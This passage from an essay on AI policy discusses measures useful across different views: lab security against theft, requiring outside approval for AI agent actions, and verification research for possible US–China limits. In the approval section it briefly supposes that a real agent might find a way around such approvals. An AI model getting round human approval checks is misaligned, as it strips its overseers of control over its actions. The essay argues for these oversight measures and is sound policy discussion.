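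Security is nearly as widely useful. People who expect a lasting lead want to stop China from stealing it, and people who fear dangerous AI want to keep it from criminals. Even someone who thinks the claim is hype can agree that companies should protect their customers' data. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would be protected against criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that level, because they aren't yet secure against current AI agents. One drawback of security, which follows from Katzke and Futerman's argument, is that a rival who can't steal the leader's work has more reason to attack it.

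Companies can also limit what AI agents may do without permission. In Luuk's simulation, a very capable agent reached its goal in a digital field 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps needed slow outside approval, it was only 2.8 times as fast, because the approvals took up most of its time. Unlike the simulated agent, a real one might find a way around the approvals. Still, such limits would be sensible for anyone worried about losing control, and for a bank worried only about expensive mistakes.

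Research on verification can go ahead without a treaty. It would test whether inspectors can tell what a data centre is being used for without learning its owner's secrets. If the US and China later wanted limits, this research could give them a way to check compliance. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China depends on such checks as much as his critics' plans do.

These measures don't remove the need to choose. A government that was nearly certain of a lasting lead, and thought a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, would consider them far too weak. Some also take years, and a rapid intelligence explosion might end before inspectors agreed on their methods. This is a reason to start the slowest ones early, while they still require little sacrifice and governments can still change course.
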